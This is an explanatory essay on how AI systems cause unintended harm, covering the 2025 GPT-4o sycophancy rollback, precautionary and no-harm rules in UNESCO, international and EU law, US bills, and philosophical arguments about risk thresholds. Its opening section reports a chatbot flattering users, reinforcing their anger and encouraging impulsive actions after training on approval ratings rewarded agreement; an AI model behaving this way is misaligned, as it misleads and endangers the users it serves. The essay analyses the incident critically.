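On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

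The problem began in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

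Before release, the company used standard sets of questions to test the updated model's ability in mathematics, coding and conversation. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of real users also tried the model, and their clicks and preferences suggested that they liked it. None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy, although the company's published principles for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

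OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. Managers had to weigh these concerns against good results. They released the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision OpenAI later said was wrong.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the staff's judgment. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, gave more weight to how hard the decision was. Odd models are common during development, it is hard to say what is odd about them, and a company may have hundreds of results to consider before a release.

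A calculation with invented figures shows how both could be right. Suppose 1 update in 20 has a serious flaw in its behaviour. Testers feel that something is off in 80% of the flawed updates and in 20% of the sound ones. If they have that feeling about an update, the chance that it is seriously flawed is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

Most such warnings would be false alarms, so a manager could reasonably think the update was probably fine. But a good score in mathematics should hardly change the 17% chance that something was seriously wrong, because a model that flatters users can be just as good at mathematics. Approval from users shouldn't reassure anyone either, since flattery may increase it. Given that 17% chance, it would have made sense to spend a few more days finding out what the testers had noticed.

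The exact fault was therefore hard to foresee from the testers' comments alone, though sycophancy was a foreseeable risk that OpenAI's staff had discussed for some time. The testers sensed that the model was behaving strangely, but the company had no test to show whether this was sycophancy. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

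### Is ignorance the main cause?

Ignorance, in the sense that nobody had thought of the harm, explains little of what happened in these cases. Researchers knew about unequal health spending, doctors knew about the limits of billing records, and OpenAI knew about sycophancy. The best example of ignorance is Waymo's original software fault, though everyone knew that the cars had to stop for school buses.

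Critics of the industry put more of the blame on incentives. The law review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) attributes harmful AI to engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. One of its examples is the rush to build medical AI early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, and built, tested and released some of them within four weeks. Later studies found that developers had made basic errors in training or testing the tools, and that none of the tools were ready for patients. Methods for avoiding those errors already existed, so a lack of time or care explains them more plausibly than a lack of knowledge in the field.

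Sambasivan and colleagues also found that incentives influenced what developers learned. Good models led to publications and jobs, whereas careful work on data brought little recognition. "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", said one developer of healthcare systems in India. The nurses, farmers and patrollers who collected the data often did so on top of their usual jobs, without adequate pay for it. A community health worker told one company that collecting good data had never raised her or his salary. When poor pay leads such workers to record too little, developers are left with a gap in their knowledge.

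How a developer responds to learning of a problem can help show whether ignorance or incentives caused it. The maker of the health algorithm confirmed the bias and worked with the researchers to reduce it, which suggests that it would have chosen differently if it had known earlier. Incentives still played a part. One aim of the care programmes was to save money, and the industry judged its products by how well they predicted cost, so the maker had little reason to check whether patients with the same score were equally ill.

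In other cases, the problem continued after people knew about it. Many healthcare organisations kept the original sepsis model after the Michigan study, although some may have had good reasons, because it performed much better at some hospitals than at others. Waymo's cars were still on the road in Austin at 7:55 on a school morning in January, after the school district had asked the company to avoid those hours. Stopping would have prevented further incidents whatever their cause, but it would also have meant less business and fewer trips in cars that crash less often than human drivers. Waymo already knew about the danger when it made its decision, so better foresight would not have settled the matter.

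These cases can't show which cause is more common overall. Researchers and journalists can describe only the harms that somebody has discovered, and they can explain a harm more easily when documents or witnesses show that someone knew. Harms that nobody has thought of are largely missing from the record, so any count of past cases will understate the role of ignorance. For the harms on record, though, developers usually could have known. Most of the missing knowledge existed somewhere, but they had too little reason to look for it or to act on it.

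### Would licensing engineers help?

Sharma proposes treating AI engineering as a profession, like medicine. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, which they would get by completing standard training and demonstrating their competence. They would then have to follow technical and ethical rules that the profession writes for each field of use. An engineer who made basic errors in a medical system could face a malpractice claim or lose the right to work.

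Training would help most when people outside the team have the missing knowledge. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, AI courses typically used small, clean datasets and taught little about collecting data, documenting it or coping with errors in it. Most of the 16 people they interviewed in the United States had specialised in AI at graduate school, yet 10 of the 16 had experienced cascades caused by the messiness of the real world. More education of the same kind would probably not have helped them much, but education in working with messy data might have.

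No course could cover every fact an engineer may need. An engineer who has studied medical AI might never read about racial differences in health spending. But a course could teach engineers to ask whether they are predicting the quantity that matters, to compare results for different groups, and, before release, to involve people who know the field. The first two habits would probably have exposed the bias in the health algorithm, and the third might have led Epic to a better definition of sepsis.

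A licence could make it easier for an engineer to refuse when managers overrule a warning, because the managers would be asking the engineer to risk their career, and a replacement would be under the same rules. That could have made a difference to the pandemic tools, where the errors were basic and the stakes were obvious. A licence would have been less likely to stop the GPT-4o update, because the testers were already experts and professional rules written before April 2025 might not have required a test for sycophancy. An engineer who refused to release a model because it felt slightly off would have had little evidence to show a professional body. OpenAI's promise to let such concerns block a release addresses the problem more directly, although it depends on the company keeping its word.

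Licensing would also miss some people whose decisions matter. Neither the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus nor the hospitals that kept the old sepsis model were building software. Licensing could exclude useful people too. In India and the African countries, most of the interviewed developers had taught themselves AI after a computer science degree, and some were building systems for places where no suitable data existed. A licence that required a specialised degree might stop their projects without providing anyone better qualified to take over.

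Engineers can't be taught about a harm that nobody knows about. Trained engineers can still check after every change that a system meets its old requirements, which might have caught Waymo's fault, and they can limit what an agent can access. But a profession bases its standards on past failures, so an engineer could follow every standard and still release a system that causes a new kind of harm.

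## What do no-harm and precautionary rules actually require?

When a carefully built system still causes harm, whether anyone has broken a no-harm rule depends on the wording of the rule.

Suppose a patient with chest pain dies in the waiting room because the hospital's triage model ranked the case too low. If the rule forbids all harm, the death is a breach, however careful everyone was. If the rule limits residual risk, one death proves little, and an inspector would have to check whether such deaths happen more often than the limit allows. If the rule requires reasonable care, the inspector would look at what the supplier and the hospital did beforehand. Lawyers call a duty to achieve a particular outcome an obligation of result, and a duty to take care an obligation of conduct.

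### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, contains some of the strictest language about AI. Under paragraph 14, no person or community "should be harmed or subordinated" at any stage of an AI system's life, whether physically, economically, socially, politically, culturally or mentally. Under paragraph 27, unwanted harms should be "addressed, prevented and eliminated". Taken alone, either sentence would rule out the triage model, because any way of sorting patients will sometimes leave the wrong person waiting.

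Paragraph 25, under the heading "Proportionality and Do No Harm", applies whenever "any harm" to people, their rights, society or the environment is possible, with no minimum severity or amount of evidence. In such cases, the risk should be assessed and measures adopted "in order to preclude the occurrence of such harm". The aim is very strict, but the duty itself is to assess the risk and adopt measures, so a hospital could do both conscientiously and a patient could still die.

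UNESCO's sentence closely resembles Article 5 of France's Charter for the Environment, which has been part of the French constitution since 2005. The French article also calls for risk assessment and for measures to "preclude the occurrence" of damage. But it covers only damage that could be serious and irreversible, and the measures have to be temporary and proportionate to the risk. UNESCO's sentence contains none of these limits.

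The mention of proportionality in the heading doesn't supply them either. Paragraph 25 uses proportionality to limit the use of AI to what is necessary for a legitimate aim. For example, the hospital shouldn't analyse patients' faces if measuring their oxygen level would be enough. The French article uses proportionality for nearly the opposite purpose, to limit the authorities' response to a danger.

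Other paragraphs make it hard to read the Recommendation as a ban on all harm. UNESCO asks for "adequate measures" to mitigate risks (paragraph 12) and "all reasonable efforts" to minimise discriminatory results (paragraph 29). It also accepts that its values and principles may conflict, and tells people to settle such conflicts case by case, with attention to proportionality and human rights (paragraph 11). A rule that allowed no harm would leave little room for that kind of judgment. More plausibly, member states agreed to aim for no harm and to take reasonable measures toward that goal.

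Paragraph 26 sets two firmer rules. AI systems should not be used for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their behaviour), and a human should have the final word in decisions that are hard to reverse or may involve life and death. The hospital could follow both rules without predicting every harm, because it only has to know what it is using the model for and who makes the decision. A doctor or nurse could take advice from the triage model but would have to make the final decision.

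No court is likely to choose between the strict and the lenient reading, because states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis".

In 2022 the UN system adopted ten principles for its own use of AI, and the first is "do no harm". Under this principle, UN organisations should not use AI in ways that cause or worsen harm to individuals or groups. They should also monitor the unintended effects of their systems, so the drafters evidently didn't expect anyone to rule out all harm beforehand. Under a separate principle on safety, organisations should prevent harm where possible and otherwise limit it.

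### The no-harm rule between states

The no-harm rule in international law began with a dispute over air pollution. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the case to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal ruled that no country may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country, if the consequences are serious and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

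So from the start, the rule set thresholds for both severity and proof. The tribunal also let the smelter stay open. It awarded compensation for past damage and imposed controls that limited emissions according to the weather and the season.

Later declarations and court decisions extended the rule to other cross-border environmental damage and made clear that it is mainly an obligation of conduct. States have to show due diligence, meaning the care a responsible government would take in the circumstances. In 2010 the International Court of Justice applied this standard to a pulp mill that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult properly before going ahead, but did not find that it had broken its duty to prevent pollution.

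The International Law Commission, the UN body that helps to write down and develop international law, set out the no-harm rule in draft articles in 2001. States should take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least minimise the risk. The commission explained in its commentary that due diligence doesn't guarantee that harm will be completely prevented where that is impossible. The articles cover activities that are very likely to cause significant harm and those with a small chance of causing a disaster.

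The International Law Commission's articles on preventing cross-border harm fit some AI harms better than others, because they cover only harm caused through physical consequences. If an AI system ran a chemical plant badly and the plant poisoned a neighbouring country's river, the case would resemble earlier ones. Bad medical advice from a chatbot to users abroad is much harder to fit in. The no-harm rule also binds states rather than companies, so it would affect developers only through national law.

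Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have an obligation to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction. People disagree about the probability, and most experts who warn of extinction don't claim that it is likely, only that the possibility can't be dismissed. The precautionary principle, they argue, is a general principle of international law and now extends to any threat to humanity's existence, even if its probability is scientifically uncertain. The right to life obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Together, these would require states to act to reduce the risk.

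The step about the precautionary principle is more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact legal scope. The United States has long preferred to call it an "approach", because a principle of law can bind a court. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether the principle had become part of general international law. The right to life has a firmer basis, since most states have accepted it by treaty. The UN committee that monitors the main treaty holds that the duty to protect life covers reasonably foreseeable threats. On that reading, governments could still dispute whether extinction through AI is reasonably foreseeable, but they could no longer call the law irrelevant.

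If the whole argument succeeds, it shows that states have a duty to reduce one very large risk. It doesn't show that they must prevent every harm from AI, or settle whether they should license developers, limit the most powerful systems or do something else.

### Four parts of a precautionary rule

The precautionary principle developed in environmental law. *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (Vargas and De Gregorio, 2026) traces its first legal forms to Germany and Sweden. Germany called it *Vorsorge*, or foresight, and promoted it at international conferences on protecting the North Sea, where governments disagreed over whether to wait for proof of damage before acting. One study has since counted 14 versions of the principle in treaties and declarations alone.

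Most no-harm and precautionary rules specify four things: how serious a threat must be, how much evidence of it is needed, what action is then allowed or required, and who has to supply the proof. A rule can be strict on one of these and lenient on another.

Five texts show the range of precautionary rules. The UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature in 1982. In 1992, governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro agreed on a declaration whose Principle 15 became the best-known version of the precautionary principle. Thirty-five scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stricter version in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The European Commission published a communication in 2000 to explain how the EU would use the principle, and a group of experts advising UNESCO proposed a definition in 2005.

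| Text | Threat | Evidence | Action | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature | Possible effects not fully understood | The activity should not proceed | On those who propose the activity |
| Rio Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on that ground | Not mentioned |
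| Wingspread statement (1998) | Harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Precautionary measures | On those who propose the activity |
| European Commission (2000) | Effects that may not meet the EU's chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Proportionate measures, open to review | Can move to the producer, case by case |
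| UNESCO's experts (2005) | "Morally unacceptable" harm | Scientifically plausible but uncertain | Avoid or reduce the harm | Not part of the definition |

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments can't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but they aren't obliged to act. A government can still decline because a measure costs too much or the damage would be minor. It can also decline because it lacks the means, since the principle applies to states "according to their capabilities".

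The Wingspread statement drops the requirement that damage be serious or irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. But it doesn't specify how much proof is enough or which measures to take, so a warning label and a complete ban could both count as precautionary.

The World Charter for Nature is stricter about knowledge than any of the other rules, because a gap in understanding is enough to stop an activity. But it accepts some damage to nature, as long as people understand the possible damage and proponents show that the expected benefits outweigh it.

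In its communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission focused mainly on preventing misuse. Vargas and De Gregorio explain that officials can't rely on intuition and must first identify a possible harm and evaluate it scientifically as fully as they can. Any measure must then be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with measures in similar cases. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure when new evidence arrives. The Commission also ruled out aiming for zero risk, which it thought rarely exists. It noted that medicines, pesticides and food additives already needed approval before sale, and left the burden of proof for other products to be decided case by case.

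UNESCO's experts paid more attention to who is harmed. They considered harm "morally unacceptable" if it threatens life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without proper consideration of human rights. They also wanted the people affected to help choose the response.

If one applies rules written mostly for the environment to AI, what they require depends heavily on which text one chooses. The possible loss of doctors' skills is an example. The Polish and Norwegian studies of colonoscopy left it unclear whether this loss occurs, but the hospital could guard against it by having its doctors sort patients without the triage model one day a week.

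Under Principle 15, the hospital couldn't reject this plan just because the two studies disagree. It could reject the plan as too expensive, or by arguing that doctors can relearn the skill, so the damage is neither serious nor irreversible. The Wingspread statement would call for some measure even if the loss were small, and the supplier would have to produce the evidence that doctors keep their skills. Under the World Charter, if the hospital treated the loss as a significant risk, it would not install the model until someone understood the effect.

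Under the Commission's rules, the hospital would evaluate the studies, compare the downsides of the unaided days with those of doing nothing, and revisit the decision whenever a better trial appeared. UNESCO's experts would probably reach a similar result, since a loss of skill that could endanger patients is plausible, but they would also want the doctors and patients to have a say.

All five texts start from a threat that people have already identified, even if only roughly. They were written for uncertainty about such threats, and help much less with ignorance, when nobody has identified the threat at all. The World Charter comes closest to covering ignorance, because under it incomplete understanding is a reason to stop.

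In 2002 the legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted the many versions of the precautionary principle into four types. Under the mildest, uncertainty doesn't rule out regulation. Another adds a margin of safety, keeping activities below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm. A stricter version requires the best available technology unless the people behind an activity show that it poses no appreciable risk. The strictest prohibits the activity until they show this. Even the strictest doesn't require proof that harm is impossible, because it refers only to "appreciable" risk.

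### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and most uses of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, added two more prohibitions, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material. These bans do little about unintended harm, because they cover uses whose dangers lawmakers could already describe.

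The Act allows the systems it classes as high-risk, but their providers must manage the risks. The list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency patients, so it would cover the hospital's triage model. The model's supplier would have to identify, estimate and take measures against the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It would also have to consider foreseeable misuse and any further risks that emerge once hospitals are using the model.

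The official wording, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, limits this duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Under-triage is clearly covered. The loss of doctors' skills is probably covered too, now that researchers have reported it in another field, because the provider could advise hospitals to have doctors keep practising without AI. Overcrowding at the hospital across town is less likely to be covered, since the provider can do little about where patients go.

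After taking these measures, the provider must judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. This indicates that the Act doesn't demand zero harm, since a rule against all harm would leave no residual risk to accept. The Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce identified risks as far as technically feasible through design, but sets no general numerical limit on the risk that may remain. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes the safeguards as proportional, with stricter controls where the possible harm is more severe.

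Much therefore depends on who makes the judgment. Vargas and De Gregorio contrast AI with medicines, where companies run the trials but a public agency decides whether to allow the product. Under EU digital law, most AI developers both produce the evidence about their systems and evaluate it, and regulators usually step in only after something has gone wrong. However, an independent body must check some high-risk systems, including many medical devices, before they are sold.

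According to Vargas and De Gregorio, the EU has not formally invoked the precautionary principle in its digital policy over the past decade, although they see elements of it in the AI Act, such as the banned practices and the technical threshold for identifying the most powerful general-purpose models. They think the principle is missing because it is harder for scientists to measure bias, misinformation or a loss of privacy than to test a chemical or a food. EU lawmakers have instead based digital law on fundamental rights and democratic values.

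That explanation works well for a social media platform but less well for a triage model, whose error rate researchers can measure on past patients, much as they would test a medical device. The EU could have used its older, science-based approach for such systems.

Many of these duties are not yet in force. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus delayed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

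The European Commission had proposed the delay because two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, missed an August 2025 deadline for technical standards. Companies use such standards to learn what they have to do, and authorities to learn what to check. It is reasonable not to enforce a duty when nobody is sure how to fulfil it. But the EU postponed only the duties, so a hospital can keep using an AI triage tool in the meantime, subject to other laws. A strongly precautionary legislator would have kept the duties and postponed the use of such systems.

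The amendment also narrowed the definition of a product's "safety component", one of the grounds on which the AI Act treats a system as high-risk. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lawmakers explain that the old definition could have classed more systems as high-risk than the risks justified. They wanted the definition to cover only systems that could harm people's health and safety or damage property.

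### A precautionary rule for the most powerful models

The precautionary principle appears by name in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the code to help developers comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. The chapter addresses "systemic risk", meaning harm on a very large scale, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon or people losing control of a model.

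Companies that sign the code recognise that the precautionary principle is important where missing or poor scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". The only consequence mentioned alongside this is a fairly modest one, that companies looking for risks should consider how quickly people are adopting AI and models are improving, not just what exists today.

Other parts of the code are more precautionary because they make stopping the default until a company has made a case for going ahead. The company may continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

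To make that case, the company defines measurable levels of danger, based mainly on what the model can do, and adds a safety margin for errors in its own tests. Suppose it decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it can carry out 50% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. If scores on its earlier tests were up to 10 percentage points too low, it might introduce the safeguards at a score of 40%. This applies Stewart's margin-of-safety version of precaution to AI. The margin must also allow for safeguards that fail and for models that improve after the test, but the company can't calculate a margin for a danger that nobody has thought of measuring.

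The company must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for its decision, including the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But the company chooses the levels and the margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. A cautious company and a reckless one could both follow the procedure and reach different answers about the same model, at least until the AI Office objected.

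Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees a strong incentive to sign because regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the Act. According to the code itself, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Druzin and colleagues criticise the AI Act for not directly confronting the risk of human extinction. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to assess the loss of human control over AI. But the code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, not the binding international duty they have in mind.

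### Approval and prohibition in US bills

Members of the US Congress have proposed stricter rules, but none of the major bills on advanced AI had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The developer would have to satisfy the government first, whereas without such a requirement the government has to find a reason to stop a release. Any delay or doubt would keep the model off the market. This would shift the burden of proof much further than the EU's code does, because the company would no longer decide for itself whether its model is fit to release.

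A regulator can require advance approval without demanding zero harm. Medicines regulators approve drugs with known and sometimes fatal side effects if the benefits are large enough. The strictness of an approval system depends on the standard the regulator applies, and a regulator that insisted on proof of complete safety would approve almost nothing.

Another proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability comes closer to an obligation of result, because developers would be responsible for the harm whether or not they intended it. But liability doesn't forbid the activity, so developers could still release a model knowing that they would sometimes have to pay for the harm it caused.

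The most restrictive bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities or has certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI…* (November 2026) that the bill would also cover systems people already use.

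The ban resembles Stewart's prohibitory version of precaution, but it is stricter in that a developer could not lift it by showing that a particular superintelligent system was safe. It is also narrower, because it prohibits a type of system regardless of whether that system would cause harm, and doesn't require permitted AI to be harmless. The hospital's triage model could go on making mistakes under the ban as long as it had none of the listed traits.

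### Do any of the texts demand zero harm?

On 16 November 2026, the EU's ethics advisory group and its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional safeguards are no longer enough for AI, and call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying it. That wording could suggest a demand for complete safety.

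But the advisers say lower-risk applications may progress more quickly, while systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. This "proportionate, risk-based approach" rules out treating every risk, however small, as a reason to refuse a system. They advise fully enforcing existing laws such as the AI Act and continuing to update them as the technology changes. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, which would address the Act's heavy reliance on developers' own judgment.

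Only UNESCO's Recommendation and the UN's internal principles contain sentences that, read literally, treat any harm as a breach. Both also include provisions about reducing or limiting harm, which implies that some will occur, and UNESCO's member states can decide how far to apply the Recommendation. The binding rules either ban particular practices or impose duties to assess risks, take care and keep the remaining risk acceptable. If a patient died because the triage model ranked them too low, the death alone would not prove that the hospital or its supplier had broken the AI Act. An investigator would still have to ask whether either organisation could reasonably have foreseen the error, and what each had done to prevent it.

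## Can a strict no-harm rule be followed at all?

The European Commission ruled out aiming for zero risk on practical grounds. Some philosophers and legal scholars go further and argue that nobody could obey a strict no-harm rule even in principle, because it would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

### When every option may harm someone

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong precautionary principle would forbid the regulation it requires, because regulation creates risks too. Under this principle, governments must regulate any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Strict testing protects patients from dangerous medicines but delays good ones for people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Tighter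 limits on arsenic can make public water so expensive that people dig private wells, which may contain more arsenic.

The cost of a regulation may itself harm people, because it can make them poorer, and poorer people tend to have worse health. Sunstein cites an estimate of one death for every $7.25 million spent, so a $200 million rule might cause nearly 30 deaths. He doesn't endorse the estimate, and other researchers dispute it. But anyone who must act on every plausible risk would have to act on this one too.

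A cancer diagnosis system shows how the argument applies to AI. Suppose a hospital could have the system read scans instead of its doctors. With invented figures, 100 patients who have cancer might divide up like this:

| | System finds the cancer | System misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors find the cancer | 73 | 7 |
| Doctors miss it | 15 | 5 |

The doctors miss 20 cancers and the system misses 12. If the hospital replaces the doctors with the system, it will miss cancers in seven patients that the doctors would have found, and if it keeps the doctors, it will miss cancers in 15 patients that the system would have found. The hospital could also use both to read every scan and follow up anything either one flags. That would leave only five missed cancers, but the system's false alarms would add to the doctors', so more healthy people would have biopsies, which sometimes cause bleeding or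 infection. A rule against leaving anyone worse off than they would have been under another option forbids all three choices.

Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. Most people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. The seven patients look like losses the system would cause, while the 15 are part of the status quo.

### Doing harm and allowing it

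A defender of the strict rule can reply that it forbids only causing harm, not allowing it. Many people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull them out. On this view, installing the system would harm the seven patients, whereas keeping the doctors would merely allow the harm to the other 15. The hospital could then follow the rule by keeping its doctors. A developer can always obey such a rule by releasing nothing.

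But it is unclear which choices count as causing harm. Cancer injures the patients, and the system only fails to detect it. If that counts as failing to help rather than harming, the no-harm rule permits the system. If the hospital instead harms the seven by taking away doctors who would have found their cancers, then a second hospital that already uses the system would harm the 15 by switching it off. Under the rule, each hospital would have to keep what it has now, although the first misses 20 cancers and the second misses 12.

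The distinction is even less useful to a regulator. A regulator that permits the system doesn't read any scans, so it only allows whatever harm the hospital does. A regulator that bans the system forcibly stops the hospital from helping 15 people. Holding back a rescuer is more than allowing a drowning, so the distinction seems to count against the ban. Defenders of precaution can answer that a regulator's job is to protect people from harm by others, so it can't excuse itself by pointing out that someone else did the harm. That is a good answer, but a regulator with a duty to protect patients has to consider all 22, including the 15 the system would help.

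It may still be reasonable to give extra weight to harm that a new system introduces. In this example, a missed cancer among the seven would have to count more than twice as much as one among the 15 to justify keeping the doctors. But a regulator that reasons this way is weighing harms against each other, which a strict rule doesn't allow.

### What a strict rule says about small chances

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as causing harm, the hospital wouldn't know whether a particular system would cause any. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers how a strict moral rule could apply to an action that might or might not break it.

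A strict no-harm rule could forbid any action that has any chance of causing harm. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that making toast carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, so this version would forbid making toast. It would also forbid every AI system that gives medical advice, since testing can't rule out harm entirely. If the rule instead forbade only actions that are certain to cause harm, it would almost never apply.

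Some absolutists try to make zero tolerance workable by forbidding only intentional harm. A pilot who bombs a military target may expect civilian deaths without intending them, and can perhaps be sure that they are unintended. Huemer raises several problems with this approach, but a simpler one for AI is that the rule would permit every unintended harm.

The remaining possibility is to set a threshold, and forbid actions whose chance of causing harm is above it. Suppose a regulator permits any system with no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever causing serious harm, and approves 10,000 systems that each have exactly that chance. If the systems fail independently, the chance of at least one serious harm is

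1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Every approval complied with the rule, but if the 10,000 systems fail independently, at least one is more likely than not to cause serious harm. If they all share a hidden fault, the chance of any harm may be only 1 in 10,000, but if harm does occur, all of them will fail together. The average number of harmful failures is one in both cases.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) argues against absolute moral rules in general by showing how risks add up. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* retells its main example. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. The rule permits killing a murderer to save the victims but never an innocent person, and a skier who doesn't realise what they are doing is innocent. Suppose the rule tolerates a 10%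 chance of killing someone innocent, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. The rule then permits shooting either skier, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%.

A regulator could avoid this by applying the threshold to all its approvals together. To keep the total chance of serious harm at 1 in 10,000, each of the 10,000 systems would have to have a chance of about 1 in 100 million. The regulator might also have to refuse a very safe system because the more dangerous ones it had already approved had reached the limit.

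Tarsney suggests that absolutists should do the opposite, judging each choice separately and setting no further limit on the combination. He admits that this makes it difficult to object to combining many small risks. For example, 1,000 actions might each save ten people and carry a 1% chance of killing an innocent person. If each is permissible, it is hard to see why pressing one button that does all of them should be wrong, though someone innocent will almost certainly die. Accepting this would bring absolutists close to permitting an action that is certain to kill ten innocent people in order to save 10,000, which they reject. AI developers have something like this button, because a single software update can reach thousands of hospitals, and they can hardly claim that releasing it was thousands of unrelated decisions.

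A threshold is also hard to justify. Tarsney derives one of 50% for the simplest cases from the principle that nobody should choose an option if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some. He concedes that this seems far too lenient for serious wrongs, since few people would want a judge to punish someone with a 49% chance of being innocent. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, instead proposes that people first rule out actions that, on average, do too badly on moral duty, and then choose the best of the rest. This explains how duties and benefits could both count, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to apply the filter to each system or to all 10,000 together.

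### When is it fair to impose a risk?

All these thresholds depend on the size of the risk, but people also care about who bears it and why. Martin Smith describes someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour, using a revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet. Each revolver has six chambers, so the chance of death is 1 in 600,000. Most people would still think the neighbour had been wronged, even if some ordinary activities are more dangerous.

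A risk threshold for each person can also favour spreading a risk across more people. In another of Smith's examples, a man can dump poison in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a 1 in a million chance of harming each of a million people. A threshold between these figures permits only the river, where the chance that he will harm someone is again about 63%. An AI developer with a million users could similarly keep the risk to each user below the threshold and still be more likely than not to harm someone.

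The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. This right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Road traffic might qualify, because most people endangered by other drivers also benefit from being able to travel. Playing Russian roulette on a neighbour doesn't qualify, because the neighbour gets no benefit from it.

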